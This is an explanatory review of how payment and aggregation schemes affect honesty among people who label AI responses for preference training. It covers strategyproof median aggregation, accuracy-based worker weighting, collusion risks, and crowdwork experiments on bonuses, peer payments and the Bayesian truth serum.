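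The charges were tested on blends of Llama 2 models, with one simulated group that wanted harmless replies and another that wanted funny ones. Without the charges, a group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its preferences, but with them, honesty was the best of the strategies tested.

### A median instead of payments

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider payments often impractical, so they instead change how the requester combines the labels. They call a method strategyproof if each worker does best by being honest, whatever the others do. They show that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof.

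One of their examples has two workers, two possible responses and two qualities, which can be called accuracy and warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on each, while B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. The first worker cares only about accuracy and the second only about warmth, so the total value to both workers is 1 for A and 0.75 for B. If the first worker pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the requester picks B. Her value then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second worker's falls from 0.5 to 0.

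In the worst case, a single strategic worker can make the trained model almost worthless to everyone by claiming to care intensely about a quality that nobody values and that only her preferred response has. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof makes honest workers' preferences weaker as their number grows, so that all of them together care only as much as the one liar claims to.

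Perfect protection can also greatly reduce the total value achieved. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with *k* workers achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total value. Suppose ten workers each have a different favourite response that is worthless to the other nine, and all of them like an eleventh response almost as much as their favourite. Choosing the eleventh gives a total value of nearly 10, while following any one worker gives about 1. But a voting theorem from the 1970s implies that a strategyproof method must always follow one fixed worker, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses picking a worker at random and following her preferences as its main example.

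To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive to lie and add an assumption about the model. Their method has four steps.

1. Fit a separate reward model to each worker's labels, with a weight for each quality, such as accuracy or warmth.
2. Calculate a margin of error for each worker's weights.
3. Take the median weight for each quality separately.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

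The added assumption is that training can change each quality without affecting the others. Under this assumption, if the weights were known exactly, the best model would maximize every quality with a positive median weight and minimize every quality with a negative one. The method would amount to a majority vote on each quality, so workers would gain nothing by claiming stronger preferences. The assumption fails in the accuracy and warmth example, where the requester can get more accuracy only by giving up warmth. Real responses often involve similar trade-offs, such as the one between detail and brevity.

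Because the requester has to estimate the weights from labels, workers may still gain a little by lying. The limit on this gain halves when each worker provides four times as many labels.

The median also loses information about how strongly people feel. Suppose two workers slightly like bluntness, with a weight of +1 each, and a third hates it, with a weight of −5. The median is +1, so the model becomes as blunt as possible, although the average is −1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this loss disappears as the number of workers grows, but this holds only if the median and average opinion are the same in the wider population. If a third of a very large crowd hates bluntness this much, adding more workers does not correct the median.

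Estimation errors cause a second loss, and the upper bound on this loss grows with the number of workers. If the number of workers doubles, each must provide four times as many labels to keep the bound from rising, which means eight times as many labels in total. The method is therefore better suited to a panel whose members each label many pairs than to a large crowd whose members each label a few.

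### Changing each worker's influence over time

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give more influence to workers whose earlier reports proved accurate. In each round, perhaps a week, workers report the probability that the first of two responses is the preferred one. The requester trains on a weighted average of these reports, finds out which response was preferred, and updates each weight:

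$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} \times (1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error})$$

where α controls how fast the weights change. This uses the same squared error as the bridge forecast, so a worker maximizes her expected weight by reporting what she believes. With 100 workers and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.2. A worker who is 60% sure keeps 95.2% of her weight per round on average if she says so, and 93.4% if she exaggerates to 90%. After 50 rounds, honesty leaves her with about 2.6 times as much expected weight.

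Hao and Duan's later paper shows that a popular alternative formula, which shrinks weights exponentially with the error, can reward workers for exaggerating. With the right formula, the weighted average's error per round approaches that of the best single worker as the number of rounds grows.

All of this depends on the requester finding out which response was preferred. In the 2024 paper, the requester learns this from customers' experience after releasing the model. A worker's "preference" is therefore a forecast of what customers will prefer. If most customers prefer the rhyming poem, a worker who prefers the unrhymed one keeps more influence by predicting their preference than by reporting her own.

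Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, apply the scheme to questions with verifiable answers. For example, two responses might disagree about whether a road is congested, and sensors under the road later show which was right. Hao and Duan acknowledge that generic crowdsourcing, such as on Mechanical Turk, has no such check. They also show that estimating the truth from workers' reports alone rewards workers for siding with the majority, so the scheme needs correct answers, even if they arrive later.

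It also assumes that workers want as much weight as possible, whatever they use it for. Someone with a political aim could forecast honestly for months and then use the influence she has gained on the few questions she cares about. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that workers care about the final model. A similar difference in assumptions explains why Hao and Duan say in their 2024 paper that the median is not truthful. In their model, each worker wants the requester to select her own report as the median, so workers converge on a common number. Workers who only want the result to be near their own view have no reason to do this.

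### How realistic the threat is

A single anonymous worker usually has little to gain from labelling dishonestly to influence the model. Suppose 60% of honest labels favour gentle answers over blunt ones, and a worker who supplies 0.5% of the labels always chooses the blunt one. The gentle share falls to 59.7% at worst, and the reward gap between gentle and blunt answers falls from 0.41 to 0.39. The worker probably doesn't know how the requester will use the labels, and may never use the model.

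Some workers supply a sizable share of the comparisons. The Mechanical Turk workers in Anthropic's select group in 2022 averaged more than 5% of the group's comparisons each. A worker can also have much more influence on a rare topic, especially if each pair gets only one label and she can choose which pairs to label.

Organised groups are a more serious threat. If a group supplies a fifth of the labels in the same example and always chooses the blunt answer, the gentle share falls to 48% and the preference reverses. Payments designed to make workers careful may not prevent this. In the earlier bonus-penalty example, a false label costs a worker about 8 cents in expected pay when a point is worth 17 cents. A group that falsified 2,000 of 10,000 labels would therefore lose about $160, or less if its members were sometimes scored against one another. Workers who collude for pay, by contrast,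 stop if the requester makes it unprofitable.

Public feedback buttons are probably easier to exploit, since their users care about the product and aren't paid. Cai and Li point out that contracts, performance tests and gold questions aren't feasible with ordinary anonymous users. A requester can still limit how many labels it uses from one account, or give less weight to a burst of similar feedback.

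The closest documented behaviour comes from experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using this game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants and stakes of $1 to $6, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU. People who knew their decisions would train an AI gave up money to teach it to be fair. They did so even when told they would never face the trained AI, according to *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, from TRIADS at WashU.

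These participants were making real choices in a game, which is different from lying on a preference form. Still, the result shows that some people will pay to influence a model from which they gain nothing. But they may not calculate the way the workers in these theories do. A follow-up, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI* (2025), reports that participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have maximized their current and future rewards. The paper's interpretation is that people rely more on intuition when training AI.

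## What paid workers do under these schemes

The theories assume that a worker understands the payment rule, believes it and acts on it. Researchers have tested this assumption on people, mostly with tasks that are easier to check than preference labels, such as finding typing errors or counting cameras in a photograph.

### Measuring honesty without an answer key

To test whether a payment makes people honest, researchers need a way to detect dishonesty. Only the worker knows her real answer to a question of taste, so researchers use substitute measures of honesty.

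One way to detect false answers is to include items that don't exist. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which names, brands and technical terms they recognised, and a third of the items were invented. Anyone who claimed to recognise an invented item was boasting, careless or mistaken, but the method can't distinguish between these causes. Among participants paid to be truthful, 54% claimed to know "interjunction", an invented grammatical term, probably because it sounds like "interjection". The method also can't detect false claims about real items. A requester could adapt it by planting pairs of identical responses and counting how often a worker calls one of them "much better".

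Another method is to give each participant a private fact that the researcher also knows, such as the colour of a sweet, so the researcher can detect every lie. But participants learn the fact without any effort, so the test can't show whether a payment makes people read carefully.

Researchers can use private coin tosses or dice rolls to detect lying in a group, but not to identify the liars. If thousands of people toss a coin and report tails only 43% of the time, some of them lied. In other settings, researchers can check the facts afterwards. In *Paying for the Truth*, a field experiment in India, farmers reported on their neighbours, knowing that their reports would help decide who won cash prizes. The experiment tested both peer payments and a rule that relied on later verification.

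Repeating questions is the easiest method to use on preference labels, but it misses consistent lies and counts an honest change of mind as a failure.

### When more money improves the work

Mason and Watts reported in 2009 that higher pay led Mechanical Turk workers to do more work, but not better work. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. But a quota system got better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

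Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found a task on which higher pay did help. They paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted typing errors. Workers who also got an unconditional extra dollar caught 1.3 more errors on average than workers who got no extra. Others got the dollar only if they caught 75% of the errors other workers had found. They also caught 1.3 more errors, but cost an average of 97 cents each instead of $1.50.

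An unconditional dollar should improve work only if careful workers can expect to earn more than careless ones. On Mechanical Turk they may, because a requester can reject bad work, and the worker then loses her pay and gets a lower approval rating. To test whether this mattered, Ho and colleagues promised some workers the 50 cents if they found one error. Among workers offered no bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer errors than those without it. So the flat rate already works as a crude performance payment, though workers have to guess how good their work must be to receive it.

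A bonus of five cents on top of the 50 did little, and each extra dollar of bonus went with about 1.4 more errors found. This suggests that quality adjustments of around 10%, like the one in the MRMR project, may be too small to have much effect. The pass mark mattered less than the size of the bonus. Setting it at 25% or 75% of the errors other workers found gave similar results, although the improvement at 25% could have been due to chance. A mark of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

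The bonus also helped when workers had to spot differences between pictures, and it helped more than an equal increase in base pay. It had little or no effect on copying out handwriting, which most workers already did almost perfectly. It also had no effect on typing out speech in heavy accents, even though workers got only about 75% of the words right. Ho and colleagues attribute these differences to whether effort improves the work. Workers who spent longer did better on the proofreading and picture tasks but not on the other two.

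They suggest that requesters run a small trial at flat pay and see whether slower workers do better. For preference labels, this would require a measure of quality, such as accuracy on pairs where one option is almost certainly better. I expect effort to matter more when workers compare two conflicting medical claims, which they can look up, than when they compare two short poems.

### Paying workers to match

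*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives for workers classifying a website's content. Workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating other workers' answers. According to Ho and colleagues, the study tested fourteen schemes, and most differed little. Of the four with performance bonuses, only the one that penalised disagreement with other workers differed significantly from the control. The bonuses were only 3 cents on top of 30, and with fourteen schemes, one could easily differ significantly by chance.

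The questions also had right answers, so a worker trying to predict what others would say had good reason to look for the right one. If she were comparing poems, trying to predict other workers' answers would lead her away from her own opinion.

Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, tested what happens when workers share a wrong expectation. Mechanical Turk workers counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct answer was 34. The researchers told some workers that such images contained 60 devices on average, told others 34, and gave the rest no figure. They compared five payments:

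- a flat 5 cents
- 1 cent plus 4 for a "reasonable" count
- 1 cent plus 4 for coming within one of another worker's count
- the peer truth serum, which paid 1 cent plus 6 for a match, but only 1 cent extra if the matching count was close to the suggested figure
- a simplified version of Prelec's truth serum

The table shows how far the average count was from 34.

| Payment | No figure suggested | Told 60 | Told 34 |
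|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable" count | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Bonus for matching | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Peer truth serum | not tested | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Prelec's truth serum | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

The peer truth serum cut the error caused by the false hint by about 85% compared with flat pay. Its advantage over ordinary matching was less certain (*p* = 0.06). The rule may have worked partly as a hint of its own, because workers offered six times the bonus for answers away from 60 could infer that 60 was wrong. To set the payments, the requester also has to know which answer workers are biased towards.

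The figures are also noisy. Each treatment had about 100 tasks, and the researchers ran the treatments one after another instead of assigning workers at random. When they repeated the flat payment at 1 cent instead of 5, the error among workers told 60 fell from 5.6 to 2.8. The peer truth serum's improvement is much smaller when compared with the 2.8 baseline.

An accurate average can also hide very inaccurate workers. If the correct count is 34, a worker who answers 24 and another who answers 44 still average 34. This matters for preference labels because many pairs get only one label.

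### The candy game

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested whether people choose honesty when they could earn more by coordinating. Nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers played the part of children collecting sweets on Halloween. Most games lasted 20 rounds. In each round, each group visited one house, which gave out M&M's either 20% or 70% of the time and gummy bears otherwise. Each player privately received one sweet and then told a clown which kind they had, and the instructions made clear that they could claim either kind. The clown paid according to all the players' claims.

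The researchers tried four peer payments, all of which made honesty an equilibrium, and one flat payment. The amounts below are per round, and each player received her average across rounds as a bonus.

| Payment | If all are honest | If all always name the same sweet | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, with more for M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of groups settled on always saying M&M's |
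| Matching, same for both sweets | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% settled on always saying gummy bears |
| Agreeing with most, but not all, of the others | $0.90 | $0.80 | No group settled on honesty |
| The same, with a larger penalty for unanimity | $0.50 | $0.15 | No group settled on honesty |
| Flat payment, playing alone | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the first two payments, at most about one group in 20 ended up honest. Dropping honesty made financial sense. Under the first payment, players who did so earned an average of $1.13 a round, 22 cents more than if everyone had been honest. When both sweets paid the same, groups tended to choose gummy bears because they were slightly more common, as some players explained in the exit survey.

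The results for the other two peer payments are more worrying for the theory. These payments removed the reward for unanimity, and groups stopped settling on one answer, but players still didn't report honestly. Under the third payment, more than half the players reported almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out a good strategy.

Faltings and colleagues object that this was a repeated game and not a task that took effort. Repetition seems realistic, since preference labelling can involve hundreds of similar decisions. The lack of effort matters more, because a player already knew her sweet and telling the truth was easiest under flat pay, whereas a labeller on flat pay can save time by not reading. Players also stayed in groups of three or four and, except for those on flat pay, saw a summary of the others' claims after every round, which a requester would never show. Because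 those on flat pay didn't see this summary, the difference in honesty isn't entirely due to pay.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule subtracts agreement across different questions, so a group that always said gummy bears would have earned nothing under it. None of the four peer payments in the experiment made this subtraction. The experiment therefore shows that people can find profitable ways to coordinate without talking, but not that they would do so under the newer schemes.

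### The truth serum, or the promise of one

Weaver and Prelec's experiments are the most encouraging evidence for the truth serum. In the first, 133 people answered 72 recognition questions. The researchers told one group that a scoring method from an MIT professor rewarded honesty and that the top-scoring third would get $25 each. They asked the control group to be honest and gave $25 each to a random third of it. Half of each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

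The second experiment divided 117 students in the same way. Those under the truth serum received a payment for each item based on their score and saw the amounts as they went along, while the control groups received a flat 25 cents an item. The bonus for claiming to recognise an item was another 25 cents. The table shows the share of invented items that people claimed to recognise.

| | Control | Control, paid to exaggerate | Truth serum | Truth serum, paid to exaggerate |
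|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum almost completely removed the temptation to exaggerate, while people's claims about real items stayed close to those of the control group. In the first experiment, participants under the truth serum took nearly a minute longer, which suggests they were more careful. In a later experiment with a bonus for exaggerating, people who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% under the truth serum.

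In the first experiment, participants didn't see their scores until the end, so they were responding to the promise that honesty would pay. They might have done the same if the formula had been nonsense. To test the payments without the promise, Weaver and Prelec paid 27 people the same amounts per item as in the second experiment, but told them only that their earnings would depend on their own responses and those of earlier participants. At first the 27 people claimed to know many invented items, but they did so less and less as the survey went on. In the last quarter, they claimed to know invented items less often than the earlier control group had.

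So the payments had some effect of their own. With only 27 people, it is hard to say how large that effect was or what exactly the participants learned. They may have noticed that they lost money when they claimed to know obscure names, which is useful in this survey but would not help them answer a question of taste.

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues ran much larger tests in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. Workers tossed a coin five times in private and earned a cent for each head they reported. The researchers also told some workers that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would get 50 cents. This message raised the share of reported tails from 43% to 47%. Assuming nobody reported a head as a tail, workers reported about 14% of their tails as heads without the message and 6% with it.

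The theory can't easily explain this improvement. The truth serum works because a person's own taste is evidence about other people's tastes, but a worker can't infer anything about other workers' coin tosses from her own. An honest worker who tossed tails therefore has no reason to expect tails to be surprisingly common. The warning about an honesty algorithm is a more likely cause.

A second test with dice compared the warning alone with the warning plus live scores next to each answer. Workers in both conditions reported their rolls more honestly than the control group, but adding the scores brought no significant further improvement. Live scores also undermine the scheme, because workers can choose whichever answer currently pays most.

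Gao and colleagues also mention a 2012 survey in which John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists whether they had used ten questionable research practices. More than 2,000 responded. The researchers promised some of them that answers scored as more truthful by the truth serum would earn a larger donation to charity. In this group, 35% admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, compared with 27% in the control group. Admissions of falsifying data were also higher, at 1.7% compared with 0.6%, but this could have been chance, and most of the ten practices showed little difference.

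In the psychologists' survey, honesty meant saying yes more often, not less often as in the recognition surveys, so the truth serum doesn't just make people cautious about saying yes. But the psychologists, like the coin tossers, never saw the scoring in use, so their answers again show the effect of a promise. A preregistered replication on rating-scale questions found no significant difference between people paid by the truth serum and people paid just for taking part.

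In the test closest to a preference question, people voted on whether to donate $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. When the majority vote was binding on everyone, 44% voted to donate, compared with 76% when the vote was hypothetical. Adding truth serum payments to the hypothetical vote lowered the share to 47%. However, the four groups averaged under 30 people, and Weaver and Prelec cite an earlier study in which the truth serum only partly removed the same bias.

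### Whether to explain the payment

Workers often find these schemes confusing. In the camera-counting experiment, 28.5% of workers under Prelec's truth serum found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other payments, and 78% thought the instructions were clear, compared with 95%. This may be why their counts were so poor. In the candy game, by contrast, 79% of those who took a quiz on the rules eventually passed it, and many of them then used their understanding to coordinate.

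Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) showed that explaining the payments can make people's reports less truthful, even when lying gains them nothing. They tested a lottery version of the rule in the bridge example, in which a better forecast gives a higher chance of winning a prize. Participants knew the true probability of each event, so an honest report was easy to recognise. When the researchers explained the payments in full, more than 40% of reports were false, usually because people moved them towards 50%. Only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Reports were most truthful when the researchers left out the numbers.

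The chances of winning can make a false report look like good protection against the less likely outcome. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. An honest report gives a worker a 36% chance of the prize if it happens and 96% if it doesn't. Reporting 30% changes these to 51% and 91%. She sees that she can gain 15 percentage points by giving up 5, and may overlook that the event is four times less likely to happen than not. Her overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%, a loss too small for her to notice from experience.

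A requester might prefer just to tell workers that honesty pays best. Weaver and Prelec did this, and thought that details of the formula could confuse workers or encourage them to game it. Under the bridge rule, the statement is true whatever anyone else does. Under most peer payments, it is true only if other workers are honest too, and it may be false for a worker who knows that her taste is unusual, in which case it would mislead her about her pay.

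### No comparison on preference labels

No published experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have compared the honesty of two groups of workers labelling AI responses, one paid by a peer scheme and the other at a flat rate. The Prolific experiment with near-certain questions used AI responses but offered both groups the same bonus. Other tests on preference data scored labels that people had already given.

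The existing experiments can't easily fill this gap. Workers in the recognition surveys could answer each item in seconds, and the candy players had nothing to read. A labeller may have to compare two long answers, and can copy a chatbot's choice, which nobody could do in 2014. A useful test would also have to run for weeks, since the candy players' behaviour changed within 20 rounds.

### What workers risk

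Peer payments make a careful worker's income less predictable. In the earlier example of two chatbots, one of which usually wins, a point is worth 62 cents to cover the effort. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a careful worker who labels 100 pairs earns about $4 on average, but less than $1.40 in roughly one batch in six. Over 25 independent batches, she would earn about $100, give or take $13. This may be tolerable for someone who labels every week, but not for someone who does one batch and needs the money. Bonuses for the top third, as in several truth serum experiments, leave two-thirds of workers without a bonus even if everyone is honest.

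A worker whose bonus depends on comparing her labels with another worker's can't find out why she lost it. A low score may mean only that the other worker was careless or had different taste. Showing her the other worker's labels would help her predict them next time, so the requester has a reason to keep the explanation vague. Other checks are easier to explain. If she fails a gold question, where the requester set the answer in advance, the requester can show her that answer and she can dispute it. If she contradicts herself on a repeated pair, she can look at both of her choices.

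A score can identify some unreliable workers. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, people with low truth serum scores tended to claim to know more invented items (a correlation of −0.60). Three people scored far below everyone else, and Weaver and Prelec suggested that removing them might improve the data. One of the three had claimed to know an obscure rum but not Jim Beam, a best-selling whiskey. That looks suspicious but could be true, so someone who loses pay or access over it should be able to say so.

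None of these experiments tested an appeals process. A requester could at least rescore a disputed batch against different workers' labels and have a person read some of the pairs before withholding pay. An appeal should not require the worker to prove her preference was right. For a question of taste, she could explain what she liked about the response, though a careless worker could get a chatbot to write the explanation.

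A simpler protection is to guarantee base pay and use scores only to add to it. Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment suggests that this need not lower quality. The guarantee made workers less careful when there was no performance bonus, but when they could earn a $1 bonus for good work, workers with the guarantee did not do significantly worse than those without it.
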